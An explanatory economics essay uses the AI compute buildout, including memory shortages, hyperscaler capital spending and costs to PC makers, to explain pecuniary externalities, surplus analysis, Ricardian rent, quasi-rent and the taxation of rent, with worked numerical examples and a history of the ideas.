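# Pecuniary externalities and Ricardian rent in speculative technology booms and the AI compute buildout

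## What the AI buildout buys, and the economics needed to judge it

Companies that build AI data centres buy memory chips, processors, electricity, construction work and credit in the same markets as everyone else. When they buy more of something whose supply grows slowly, its price goes up. Other buyers then pay more or go without, and the owners of the scarce input earn more. Economists call the effect on other buyers a pecuniary externality because it works only through market prices. The owners' extra income is a Ricardian rent (after the early nineteenth-century English economist David Ricardo) if it comes from scarcity and nobody is holding supply back. This kind of price rise can happen whether or not the economy is using its resources well.

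HP's finance chief told analysts in November 2026 that memory and storage had risen from between 15 and 18 percent of the cost of a PC's parts to nearly 40 percent within one financial year, according to Alspach (2026), *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*. OpenAI wants memory too, and in October 2025 it announced partnerships with the Korean groups Samsung and SK to increase the supply of advanced memory for Stargate, its data-centre programme. ITPro's *OpenAI signs series of AI data center deals with Samsung* gives the target as 900,000 wafer starts a month of DRAM, the working memory in almost every computer. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.) The target is for later in the decade, and Contrary Research thinks the two suppliers are unlikely to reach it until about 2029. It traces the common claim that OpenAI will take 40 percent of world output to projections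 of future capacity.

HP and OpenAI mostly want different kinds of memory, but both kinds are made from the same wafers. AI servers use high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking chips, and laptops use simpler modules. *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025), from the market-research firm IDC, calls the choice between them a "zero-sum game" because a wafer used in a stack for an AI processor cannot also be used in a laptop. By October 2026 AI companies and cloud providers were signing supply contracts of three to five years, so the bidding looked little like an auction. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes memory makers committing most of their output this way. Smaller buyers are affected first. The laptop maker Schenker raised its prices in September 2026, when laptop memory cost six times what it had a year before, according to *DDR5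 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months* (Morales, 2026).

### How large the buildout is

The compute buildout is the construction of data centres, with their chips, memory and power supply, to train and run AI models. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta do much of the buying. In the third quarter of 2026 their combined capital spending, which goes on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines, was more than $210 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), who compiles the figures from company results in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that this was 84 percent more than a year earlier. As of 30 October 2026, the companies forecast a combined $720–740 billion for the full year: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta.

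Dividing that total by US gross domestic product would be misleading, because the companies also build abroad and some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, for example, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the quarter. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, the economist Jason Furman instead measures spending inside the United States. He puts spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment that fill them at about 2½ percent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. Some of this would have happened without an AI boom. The part above the 2015–2022 trend had reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026.

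*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects a higher figure, a yearly average of 3.6 percent of GDP over 2025–2032, assuming developers complete 183 gigawatts of US capacity by 2032. Spending on that scale would be larger relative to the economy than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms.

Most of the money goes on equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a campus drawing 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 average American households, costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. Alphabet reports a similar split. About 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest went on data centres that should last seven to 40 years.

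Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, with capital costs spread over the life of the assets. Besides servers and networking, this covers the building, substations, fibre cable, energy, maintenance, staff, land, water and taxes. The estimate depends heavily on how long the servers last. If the computing equipment lasts three years, the annual cost is about $13 billion. Epoch AI's assumptions about the price and use of electricity imply a power bill of around $0.6 billion, or about 7 percent of the $8.5 billion total. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the owner's costs by only about 7 percent, so the owner could absorb it more easily than most factories or households could.

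### Who else wants the same inputs

Memory goes into phones, cars and games consoles as well as laptops and servers. Processors for AI often share production lines with other chips, as Lichtenberg and Kumar (2026), in *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs*, point out, so the makers of PCs, phones and cars are after the same factory time. Every household, shop and factory on a grid draws on the same electricity supply. (More demand does not always make power dearer, since a grid has large fixed costs to share out. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, describes a study that found average retail prices falling as data centres grew, at least up to 2024.)

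Transformers, switchgear and other grid equipment also go to utilities replacing old lines and to wind farms, solar farms and factories that need a connection. Electricians, pipefitters and engineers could otherwise work on houses, hospitals or factories. Land near power lines and fibre also suits warehouses, and some of it would otherwise be used for homes or crops. Credit has the widest range of other users, from home buyers and small firms to governments. The largest AI companies used to pay for most of their construction out of earnings, but they are turning to leases, joint ventures and debt. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the combined capital spending of five of them (the four above and Oracle) to exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time in 2026.

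These markets differ in geographic reach. Furman assumes that imports supply about 90 percent of the computers in the US buildout but only about 10 percent of the construction. A data centre in Virginia therefore competes with laptop buyers worldwide for memory and with nearby builders for electricians.

### Supply, demand and surplus

Demand is the quantity buyers want at each price, and supply is the quantity sellers offer. The price settles where the two are equal. A large new buyer adds to demand, so the price rises until existing buyers cut back, sellers produce more, or both.

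Supply elasticity measures how far sellers respond. It is the percentage by which the quantity supplied rises when the price rises by one percent. If memory prices go up 50 percent and output grows 10 percent, the elasticity is 0.2. Its counterpart on the other side of the market, demand elasticity, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one percent. For small changes, the two together determine how far a new buyer moves the price:

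price rise ≈ increase in demand at the old price ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

If AI companies add 10 percent to the demand for memory and the demand elasticity is 0.4, the price rises by about 4 percent when the supply elasticity is 2 and by 20 percent when it is 0.1.

The elasticity of supply depends on how long sellers have to respond. Lichtenberg and Kumar note that a new chip factory takes years to build and can cost tens of billions of dollars, and that manufacturers hesitate because they would bear the loss if demand collapsed. The elasticity of total memory supply is therefore close to zero over a few months, but may be considerable over five years. The supply of one memory product can also be far more elastic than the total supply. Memory makers can produce more high-bandwidth memory fairly quickly by moving wafers away from laptop modules, which is why a surge in AI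 demand affects HP.

Economists measure what a price rise does to each party by the change in its surplus. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would have paid and the price. Producer surplus is the difference between the price and the least a seller would have accepted. Suppose memory makers can produce exactly 100 modules a month at a cost of $40 each. Each laptop buyer wants one module, and the most they would pay falls evenly from $200 for the keenest buyer to $100 for the hundredth. The price settles at $100. Buyers would have paid up to $150 on average, so their total surplus is $5,000. The makers earn $60 above cost on each module, for a total surplus of $6,000.

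An AI company then enters the market, willing to pay up to $175 each for 50 modules. The price rises to $150, and only 50 laptop buyers remain. Laptop buyers' total surplus falls to $1,250, while the makers' surplus rises to $11,000 even though they produce no more modules than before.

### Efficiency and the first welfare theorem

An outcome is Pareto efficient, a term named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no one can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. This is a weak standard, since even a very unequal outcome can meet it if any help for the poor would make the rich worse off. A change can also harm someone and still lead to a Pareto efficient outcome. The AI company's arrival hurts laptop buyers, so it is not a Pareto improvement (a change that benefits some people and harms none), but the new division of the modules may be Pareto efficient.

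Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu each published a modern proof of the first welfare theorem in 1951. Under its conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome. The theorem requires a market for everything people care about, including goods delivered later or only if some event occurs. No buyer or seller can be large enough to influence prices, and people must know what they are buying. Nobody's activity can affect others outside the price system, as the exhaust from a gas turbine does; economists call such an effect a technological externality. A further technical condition is that people always prefer at least a little more of something.

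The proof starts from another outcome that some people prefer and nobody likes less. Those who prefer it must have been unable to afford their share of it at market prices, or they would have chosen it. Everyone else's share must cost at least as much as what they have now. Together, the shares cost more than the whole economy's income. But firms already make the most profitable use of their resources at those prices, so the economy cannot produce anything worth more, which rules out the alternative.

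The memory market does not meet these conditions. IDC names three manufacturers that dominate production, so it is doubtful that sellers take the price as given. A small laptop maker in 2024 had no market in which to insure itself against an AI boom. Multi-year contracts provide some of that protection, but mainly to the largest customers. When a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, but it takes separate evidence to show whether the outcome is wasteful, and by how much.

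### Speculative investment, and three questions to keep apart

An investment is speculative when its return depends mainly on uncertain future demand or resale prices, not on present earnings. Much of the buildout is at least partly speculative. In remarks that Fitzgerald quotes, Meta's management concedes that its AI agent Muse is "very compute-intensive to run" and expects profits once its revenue lines have grown. Other spending serves cloud customers who are already paying.

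"Speculative" is a neutral term here. Companies that fund drug trials or drill for oil are speculating, and some of them make large profits. Suppose the AI company in the example thinks each module is equally likely to earn it $300 or $50. A module is then worth $175 on average, so buying at $150 is rational even though half of such purchases lose money.

Who loses from the purchase, who gains, and whether total value falls are separate questions. The table gives each party's surplus in dollars.

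| | Before the AI company arrives | After, if a module earns it $300 | After, if a module earns it $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop buyers | 5,000 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Memory makers | 6,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| AI company | 0 | 7,500 | −5,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 19,750 | 7,250 |

Laptop buyers lose $3,750 and memory makers gain $5,000 whether the bet succeeds or fails. Total value rises by $8,750 if it succeeds and falls by $3,750 if it fails. A higher total does not make the result fair, because each dollar counts equally whoever receives it, and willingness to pay depends on income as well as need.

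Even working out who loses takes some care with real companies. HP's revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 9.3 percent higher than a year earlier, and its earnings beat forecasts. It may have passed much of the extra cost on to customers; IDC had reported in December 2025 that the big PC makers were warning clients of price rises of 15 to 20 percent. Other customers respond by not buying. IDC's *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026) forecast in June that PC shipments would fall by 11.3 percent over the year. Dell is on both sides of the bidding because it sells both AI servers and PCs. *Dell and HP beat expectations, but their fortunes are diverging* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Dell took in about $22 billion from AI servers in its latest quarter and $12.9 billion from its PC division. Its shareholders may gain substantially while its laptop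 buyers pay more.

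## Pecuniary externalities, or harm done through prices

A pecuniary externality is any effect, good or bad, that one party's buying or selling has on others only through market prices. AI companies' purchases make HP pay more for memory, but they do not change how many laptops HP can assemble from a given set of parts. A technological externality affects others even if prices stay the same. For example, if a data centre makes the grid less reliable, a nearby factory loses production in a blackout regardless of what it pays for electricity.

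The two effects enter a laptop maker's profit in different places:

profit = p × F(m, n) − r × m − w × n

A firm buys m memory modules at price r and n hours of labour at wage w, makes F(m, n) laptops and sells them at price p. Someone else's action has a pecuniary effect on the firm if it changes p, r or w. It has a technological effect if it changes F, the number of laptops that the same modules and labour can produce. Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* explains that economists of the 1950s and 1960s often marked the difference with a semicolon. In F(m, n; z), the firm pays for everything before the semicolon, and z is something that affects production but has no price, such as smoke from next door. Similarly, a higher price reduces what a household can afford, while pollution leaves it worse off with the same purchases.

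### How economists came to set price effects apart

The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), described many cases in which a producer's costs differ from the costs to society. Some, like factory smoke, are now called technological externalities. Pigou also suggested that industries whose costs rise as they expand produce too much, and that governments should tax them.

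Stockfisch, in *External Economies And Diseconomies*, illustrates the reasoning with an industry that employs 100,000 workers at a wage of $10.00. To attract another 1,000, employers must raise everyone's wage to $10.50. The wage bill rises by $60,500, or $60.50 for each additional worker, so it looks as if each extra unit of output costs society $60.50.

Dennis Robertson and Frank Knight showed in 1924 what was wrong with this. The industry has to offer a new worker $10.50 because that is what the worker can earn elsewhere, so the rest of the economy gives up $10.50 worth of output. The other $50 is a transfer from employers to people who already worked in the industry, in the form of higher pay. Howard Ellis and William Fellner restated the point in 1943, writing in a passage Lagueux quotes that the extra pay is a rent, and that "rent is not a cost in social resources."

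Knight also took up Pigou's example of two roads between the same towns, one good but narrow, the other broad but bad. Too many drivers choose the good road because none of them counts the delay they cause others. Pigou proposed a tax. Knight replied that a private owner would charge a toll with the same effect (Medema 2020, *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?*). A new driver on the free road slows the others down, which is a technological externality. If the owner charges a toll, a new driver harms the others mainly by pushing it up, and the higher toll keeps away those who value the trip least.

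Jacob Viner named the two effects in an article on cost curves, first presented in Vienna in September 1930. *Three outstanding NOeG presentations* (Gehrke, 2019) dates its publication to 1931, though other historians give 1932. Viner thought pecuniary "diseconomies" mattered greatly in practice, because an expanding industry usually drives up the prices of its inputs. Technological ones were harder to find, and his best example was an industry whose own lorries clog the roads.

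In a note added in 1950, Viner argued that if the economy's total inputs are fixed, every industry that grows faster than the rest will face this rise in input prices. The shrinking industries do not release inputs in the proportions the growing one needs. For example, data-centre builders need electricians, but a closing restaurant mostly releases cooks and waiters.

Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, tried to clear up the remaining confusion. He defined the first concept as "direct interdependence" between people or firms, which does not operate through the market. He argued that a competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient when there is no such interdependence. Medema recounts that Scitovsky thought these effects hardly mattered in practice, because regulation usually took care of smoke and noise, and examples between firms were rare. The later growth of environmental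 economics makes that judgement look poor, but economists still use the definition.

The second concept covers price effects that help others. Suppose high profits lead steelmakers to build new mills. Steel becomes cheaper, and carmakers' profits rise. Scitovsky argued that steelmakers' profits are a poor guide to how much they should invest, because steelmakers do not receive the carmakers' gain. Stockfisch doubts that this justifies central planning, since planners also lack information and may make fewer but larger mistakes.

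The benefit may also not reach the customers. If coal mines send more freight by rail, the railway's cost per tonne may fall, but a railway without competitors can keep the saving unless a regulator makes it cut its charges.

In *Efficiency in government through systems analysis* (1958), McKean brought the distinction into the appraisal of public projects, especially water projects. Under the rule that economists came to adopt, an agency planning a dam counts the crops lost on flooded farmland as a cost, but not the higher wages that other builders must now pay, because construction workers receive them. In *Divergences Between Individual and Total Costs Within Government* (1963), McKean reports general agreement that people should not take pecuniary effects into account when they make decisions.

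### A market with 100 units

Suppose sellers have exactly 100 units of some input, and ordinary buyers want 200 − 10P units at a price of P dollars. The price settles at $10, where these buyers want all 100 units. AI companies then want 110 − 4P units as well. Total demand is now 310 − 14P, which equals 100 at a price of $15. Each group buys 50 units.

Ordinary buyers would buy nothing at $20, so their surplus is a triangle under the demand line. It was (20 − 10) × 100 ÷ 2 = $500 and is now (20 − 15) × 50 ÷ 2 = $125, a loss of $375. Of this, $250 is the extra $5 they pay on each of the 50 units they still buy. The other $125 is the surplus they used to get from the 50 units they no longer buy.

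Sellers receive $5 more on each of 100 units, so they gain $500. The AI companies would stop buying if the price reached $27.50, so their surplus is (27.50 − 15) × 50 ÷ 2 = $312.50. Adding the three changes gives a net gain of $437.50.

Ordinary buyers do lose. Someone who would have paid $14 now goes without and isn't compensated. But the units have moved to buyers who value them more. Ordinary buyers valued the 50 units they gave up at between $10 and $15 each, or $625 altogether. The AI companies value them at between $15 and $27.50 each, or $1,062.50 altogether, and the difference is the $437.50. As with the laptop buyers earlier, the ordinary buyers' loss would be the same if the AI companies' bet failed, so its size isn't evidence of waste.

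Ordinary buyers would pay up to $375 to keep the AI companies out of the market, and the AI companies would lose $312.50 by leaving, so a payment of $340 would make both groups better off. But the sellers would lose $500 if the AI companies left, so they could outbid the ordinary buyers to keep their new customers. The deal would benefit the two groups of buyers only by taking a larger amount from the sellers.

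James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine gave a general version of this test in 1962. They call an external effect "Pareto-relevant" only if changing the behaviour behind it could help someone without harming anyone. Even some technological externalities fail the test. In an example from the economics blog Knowledge Problem, a person pays the neighbours to grow more flowers. If the neighbours would have planted the same number anyway, the payment only transfers surplus.

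The arithmetic treats this market in isolation. Gehrke explains that Piero Sraffa pointed out in 1925 that this can mislead when a few industries share an input. If apple growers expand and push up the rent of orchard land, pear growers' costs rise too, so an analyst cannot hold the price of pears fixed. AI companies similarly raise the prices of several laptop parts at once. Higher storage prices may reduce the number of laptops people buy, and therefore the demand for laptop memory, so a calculation for memory alone would be only approximate.

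### The argument for leaving price effects alone

The standard case against correcting pecuniary externalities rests on five premises:

1. The newcomers affect others only through the price.
2. Sellers receive whatever buyers pay, so a price rise on a unit that the same person would have bought anyway is a transfer.
3. Everyone takes the price as given, and it settles where demand equals supply. Each unit then goes to someone willing to pay at least the price, and nobody who goes without values it at more than the price.
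4. The price change does not worsen a failure in another market. (It can do so where people borrow against assets, since a fall in asset prices then reduces how much others can borrow.)
5. A dollar counts equally whoever receives it, or the government deals with distribution separately, through taxes and benefits.

The first three premises imply that the newcomers already pay for the units they take from others. In the example, the AI companies pay $750 for units that the previous buyers valued at $625. Together with the fourth premise, they imply that the new outcome is efficient. The fifth premise is about fairness, and without it an efficient outcome may still need correction.

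Taxing the AI companies for the ordinary buyers' $375 loss would charge them a second time and reduce the total gain. Spreading that loss over the companies' 50 units gives a tax of $7.50 a unit, and the companies would then buy only about 29 units. The other 21 would go back to people who value them less, and the total gain would fall by about $80, even counting the tax revenue as a benefit.

### Queues and very large buyers

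Suppose the law holds the price at $10 after the AI companies arrive. Buyers now want 170 units, but there are still only 100. If buyers have to queue and all value their time equally, the queue grows until the time spent waiting for each unit is worth $5. Each group again gets 50 units and ordinary buyers again lose $375, but the sellers gain nothing, because buyers lose the extra $5 per unit in time instead of paying it to them. Total surplus is $62.50 lower than before the AI companies came. The first premise fails because the harm no longer comes through the price. Each person who joins the queue makes others wait longer, as on Pigou's crowded road.

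A lottery avoids the waiting. If every unit requested at $10 has the same chance of success and winners cannot resell, ordinary buyers lose about $206 on average, much less than at the market price. But some units go to people who value them at barely $10, while some who would pay $25 get none. Stockfisch adds that a price held too low encourages those who get supplies to waste them, as when managers use workers less carefully at $10.00 than at $10.50. Long-term contracts can also cause rationing if a memory maker turns away a small customer who would have paid more than the contract holder.

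Now suppose the price is free to move but a single company is the only AI buyer. Each extra unit it buys raises the price of every unit by 10 cents, so it has a reason to buy less. Its profit is highest when it buys about 39 units at $13.89. The ordinary buyers lose less than before, but about 11 units stay with people who value them less than the AI company does. This is why economists do not want buyers to take pecuniary effects into account. A sole employer in Stockfisch's labour market would likewise treat $60.50 as the cost of another worker and hire too few.

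Changes in surplus compared with the market before the AI companies arrive, in dollars:

| | Market price | Queue at $10 | Lottery at $10 | One large AI buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary buyers | −375 | −375 | −206 | −313 |
| Sellers | +500 | 0 | 0 | +389 |
| AI companies | +312.50 | +312.50 | +360 | +340 |
| Total | +437.50 | −62.50 | +154 | +416 |

The ordinary buyers do best in the lottery, so anyone who cares mainly about them could reasonably prefer it, even though the total gain is almost three times as large at the market price.

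### Second homes, poor buyers and fairness

When city dwellers buy second homes in a village, house prices rise. Locals who own their homes become wealthier, and those who rent may never be able to buy. Suppose a local family can raise at most $200,000 for a house and a city buyer offers $300,000. On the surplus measure, the house should go to the city buyer.

But if the family had inherited the same house, it might have refused even $350,000, in which case staying would be efficient. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, and which one occurs depends on who owned the house at the start. Efficiency therefore cannot settle who ought to be able to live in the village. Second homes may also do harm that doesn't work through prices. If half the houses stand empty in winter, the village may struggle to find volunteers for its fire brigade, and even the standard argument allows for correcting that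 kind of harm.

Poverty raises a similar problem in the market for memory. A student who needs a laptop to finish a degree may be unable to pay another $100, while a company can easily pay it for a server of little use to anyone. Willingness to pay then understates the student's need. In the 100-unit example, the gainers receive $812.50 and the ordinary buyers lose $375. The change does more harm than good if a dollar matters more than about 2.2 times as much to the ordinary buyers as to the gainers. Under the common assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, this happens if the ordinary buyers' incomes are less than about 46 percent of the gainers'. The gainers are companies, so the relevant incomes are those of their owners and staff, who are not all rich.

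Pigou took this concern seriously. According to Medema, he thought a gain in economic output might not be worth having if it came at the expense of workers and the poor. Later welfare economists adopted Pareto efficiency partly to avoid weighing some people's gains against others' losses, as Hla Myint observed in 1948. A finding that a price rise is efficient therefore does not answer the student's complaint.

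Giving money to poor students would target the need better than a government cap on the price of memory. A cap would also help wealthy people buying gaming PCs, and it could bring back the queue, whereas cash would leave the price free to ration supply. But cash only helps if the government actually provides it, and the taxes that pay for it have costs of their own.

Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way around the problem in 1939. Under their compensation test, a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The AI companies' arrival passes because the sellers alone could pay the ordinary buyers $375 and keep $125. If they did pay, nobody would be worse off and the change would be a Pareto improvement. But the test requires only that payment be possible, and if nobody pays, the ordinary buyers are still $375 worse off.

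Some compensation happens without any policy, for instance when a laptop buyer's pension fund owns shares in a memory maker. Compensating everyone else would be difficult, because a government would have to work out what each person would have bought at the old price, including people who gave up on buying a laptop. The winners and losers also often live in different countries. South Korea's government can tax Samsung's extra profits, but it has little reason to send the money to students in Brazil.

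## Ricardian rent, or who gains when supply cannot grow

The sellers in the 100-unit example gained $500 without producing anything extra. British landowners gained in a similar way during the Napoleonic Wars, when grain prices and farm rents both rose. Ricardo argued in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) that the high price of grain caused the high rents, rather than the reverse.

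### Three grades of land

Ricardo starts with a new settlement that has more good land than it needs. Nobody would pay to use a field when an equally good one is free. As the population grows, the good land runs out and farmers turn to worse land. In his example, the same labour and capital produce 100 quarters of corn on a first-grade field, 90 on a second-grade field and 80 on a third-grade field. (A quarter is eight bushels.)

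Suppose any field costs £360 a year to farm, including the ordinary profit a farmer could earn elsewhere. Farmers will work third-grade land only if its 80 quarters sell for at least £360, so the price must reach £4.50 a quarter. At that price a first-grade field brings in £450, £90 more than it costs to farm. The landlord can charge the whole £90 as rent, because a farmer on third-grade land would earn just as much by paying it and moving to the better field.

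Yearly rent of one field as worse land comes into use:

| Worst land in use | Price of a quarter | First-grade field | Second-grade field | Third-grade field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grade | £3.60 | 0 | not in use | not in use |
| Second grade | £4.00 | £40 | 0 | not in use |
| Third grade | £4.50 | £90 | £45 | 0 |

The cost of farming third-grade land determines the price of corn, and farmers pay no rent on that land. Ricardo concluded that "a rent is paid because corn is high". If landlords waived the £90 and £45 rents, corn would still cost £4.50, because the settlement would still need the third-grade harvest. Ricardo wrote that waiving rent would only let some farmers "live like gentlemen".

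Marshall showed in *Principles of Economics* (1890) that bad land lowers the rent of good land. If a flood ruined the third-grade fields, corn would be scarcer, its price would rise above £4.50 and the better fields would earn more.

Better farming can reduce rents. In another of Ricardo's examples, a farmer invests four equal portions of capital, which yield 100, 90, 80 and 70 quarters of grain. The total is 340, and the landlord's rent is 60, the sum of what each of the first three portions yields above the fourth. An improvement then adds 25 quarters to each portion. The first three now produce 345 quarters, which is enough to meet demand, so the farmer drops the fourth and the rent falls to 30. All four portions can go into the same land, so rent doesn't depend on differences in the quality of fields.

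Ricardo's conclusion applies to farmland as a whole. For a single crop, part of the rent can be a real cost. If a first-grade field could earn its landlord £30 a year as pasture, a corn farmer has to pay at least £30 to keep it in corn. Only the other £60 of the rent is economic rent, the amount beyond what is needed to keep the field in its present use.

### Other things in fixed supply

Ricardo used "rent" only for what a tenant pays for the soil's "original and indestructible powers". He counted payments for barns, drains and fences as a return on the landlord's capital. Economists now apply his reasoning to anything whose supply cannot grow.

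Suppose the price of corn reaches £6 and there is no fourth grade of land. The three fields then earn £240, £180 and £120. Even the worst field earns a rent, and the price depends on how much buyers will pay for a harvest that farmers cannot increase.

Marshall imagines a shower of a few thousand meteoric stones, harder than diamonds, after which nobody can find any more. Manufacturers want them for cutting, so the owners' income depends on that demand and on the number of stones, and there is no cost of production to bring it down. Substitutes can still limit that income. As long as some stones do jobs that steel tools could do equally well, no stone can be worth much more than the steel tools that would replace it in those jobs. Owners can also work the stones in double or triple shifts, though each extra hour adds less.

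When demand rises, the gain goes to whoever owns the stones at the time. If a stone earns $100 a year and investors want a 5 percent return, it sells for $2,000. If its income doubles and investors expect that to last, the price rises to $4,000. The owner gains $2,000, but the next buyer earns only the usual 5 percent if demand holds up, and loses money if it falls back.

### Quasi-rent, monopoly rent and ordinary profit

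People can make more of most inputs, given time. Marshall used the term "quasi-rent" for the income from "old investments of capital", such as existing machines. Suppose a printing press must earn £150 a year above its running costs to repay its owner with an ordinary profit, and a surge in demand for books raises that income to £400. Until manufacturers can deliver more presses, the whole £400 is a rent, since the owner would keep the press running for any income above its running costs. Over a longer period, competition from new presses removes £250 of that income, leaving the £150 needed to justify building a press.

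Marshall compared the process to a valve that lets in new supply when expected earnings exceed the cost of production and shuts when they fall short. A slump in demand can therefore leave the press earning £50 a year, or almost nothing, until enough old presses wear out.

Monopoly rent comes from holding supply down. A single authority that owned all of Marshall's stones and worked each one to the full would still be earning a scarcity rent. Suppose there are 100 stones, which cost nothing to run, and users would pay $100 a day each for all 100 or $150 each for 80. A sole owner earns $10,000 a day by hiring out every stone and $12,000 by keeping 20 idle. The first $10,000 is Ricardian rent and the other $2,000 is monopoly rent. If demand follows a straight line between the two prices, users lose $4,500 a day, which is $2,500 more than the owner gains. That $2,500 is the value of the work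 the 20 idle stones would have done.

Ordinary profit is what capital could earn elsewhere at similar risk, so none of it is rent. The farmer on third-grade land earns only ordinary profit.

A company's accounts do not separate these kinds of income. An analyst can distinguish them better by asking how much sellers would produce if a tax took the income away, and how the price would change once newcomers could enter the market.

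| | Quantity if a tax takes the income | Price once others can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Ricardian rent | No change | Stays high, because newcomers cannot create more of the scarce input |
| Quasi-rent | No change at first, then a fall as owners stop replacing old capacity | Falls to the cost of new capacity |
| Monopoly rent | Stays at the restricted level | Falls as rivals supply what the seller held back |
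| Ordinary profit | Falls as capital moves elsewhere | No change, because the price only just covers costs |

The tax question alone cannot distinguish monopoly rent from Ricardian rent. If a tax takes half of the stone owner's profit, the owner still prefers half of $12,000 to half of $10,000, so the 20 stones stay locked away. The entry question is hard to answer early in a boom, because new capacity takes time to build even when nobody blocks it. It helps to know whether sellers are running at full capacity and whether they are expanding. A chip maker's profit may contain all four kinds of income at once.

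### Taxing rent

Suppose the government takes half of all land rent. The owner of a first-grade field pays £45, the owner of a second-grade field pays £22.50 and the owner of a third-grade field pays nothing. Third-grade land costs the same to farm as before, so corn still sells for £4.50. Ricardo concluded that a tax on rent falls entirely on landlords. It also does not discourage anyone from bringing new land into use, because the worst land in use yields no rent.

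A tax on every cultivated field works differently, as Ricardo explained, because it also falls on the worst land. If the tax is £36 a field, farming third-grade land costs £396, and the price must rise to £4.95 if the settlement still needs that corn. Consumers then bear the whole tax. The owner of a first-grade field gains, with £99 left over instead of £90.

Ricardo also pointed out that tenants usually pay for the land and the buildings together, so a tax on the whole payment reduces the return on new barns. Landlords would not build barns on the worst land until corn became expensive enough to cover the tax. Ricardo expected them to find ways to separate the two payments.

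A tax on quasi-rent has the same effect, but with a delay. In Marshall's example of a tax on printing presses, the existing presses keep working, so the output and price of printing do not change at first and the owners bear the tax. As presses wear out, printers replace them only if they expect to make an ordinary profit after paying the tax. The supply of printing therefore shrinks until its price has risen enough to allow that profit, and by then customers bear most of the tax.

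Taxing only unusually high profits does not avoid the problem. Suppose a press is equally likely to earn £250 or £50 in any year. The average is £150, just enough to justify buying it. If the government takes everything above £150, the average falls to £100 and nobody buys a new press. Marshall noted that a firm earning 50 percent on its capital in one exceptional year may only be making up for bad years.

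A one-off tax on existing presses would not affect future investment, but only if investors believed the government would not repeat it. The government could instead share the costs as well as the earnings. With a 50 percent tax and an immediate refund of half the price, a £1,000 press costs its owner £500 and earns them half as much each year. The rate of return is the same as without the tax, as long as the government also refunds half of any losses.

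### How supply elasticity divides the extra revenue

The formula given earlier for the effect of a new buyer on the price also shows how much of a boom's extra revenue is rent. Let d be the increase in demand at the old price, as a fraction of the original quantity. Let s be the supply elasticity, e the demand elasticity and p the fraction by which the price rises. Sellers respond to the higher price by offering s × p more. Buyers want d more than before, minus the e × p that the higher price puts them off buying. The price settles where the two are equal:

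s × p = d − e × p

so p = d ÷ (s + e)

The quantity sold rises by s × p, which is s × d ÷ (s + e). For small changes, revenue rises by the sum of the increases in price and quantity, or (1 + s) × d ÷ (s + e). Dividing the price increase by this sum gives the share of the extra revenue that is simply a higher price:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + s)

The demand elasticity affects how much revenue rises, but not how the increase divides between price and quantity. The table assumes a 10 percent increase in demand and a demand elasticity of 0.5.

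| | Supply elasticity 0.25 | Supply elasticity 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in price | 13.3% | 2.2% |
| Rise in quantity | 3.3% | 8.9% |
| Rise in revenue | 16.7% | 11.1% |
| Share of extra revenue that is higher price | 80% | 20% |

When sellers compete, the same share of the extra revenue adds to their surplus, and the rest pays for the resources used to produce the additional output. This holds exactly, even for very large changes, if the supply elasticity is the same at every price. When supply is completely fixed, all of the extra revenue is rent.

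The two columns can also describe one market at different times. If the supply elasticity is 0.25 in the first year of a boom and 4 once new factories open, most of the price rise and most of the quasi-rent disappear. Until then, spending is a poor guide to output because, as the first column shows, it grows five times as fast as the quantity buyers receive.

### Goolsbee's studies of equipment and scientists

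The economist Austan Goolsbee published two studies in 1998 of how prices respond when the US government stimulates demand. One was about the investment tax credit, which let companies subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their tax bills. The working-paper version, *Investment Tax Incentives, Prices, and the Supply of Capital Goods* (Goolsbee 1997), used changes in these incentives to estimate how demand affects equipment prices. A 10 percent credit raised prices by 3.5 to 7 percent, and the effect lasted several years. It was largest for equipment with long order backlogs, little competition from imports or many buyers who could use the credit. The wages of workers who made the equipment also rose.

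Goolsbee put the short-run supply elasticity at about 1, so half of any extra spending would go to higher prices. The demand elasticity was above 1. If it was 1.5, a 10 percent credit would increase demand by about 15 percent at the old price, and the formula gives a price rise of 6 percent, which is within the range Goolsbee found.

Later work casts doubt on Goolsbee's result. Whelan (1999) found that changes in the tax incentives coincided with changes in equipment makers' costs, and that controlling for those costs removed the link between the incentives and prices. House, Mocanu and Shapiro (2017), in *Stimulus Effects of Investment Tax Incentives*, reproduced Goolsbee's finding with the original data, but the effect shrank when they used revised data and more years. Using data on 30 types of equipment from 1959 to 2009, they estimate that a subsidy of one percentage point raises purchases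 by about 2 percent and domestic production by about 1 percent, with little clear effect on prices.

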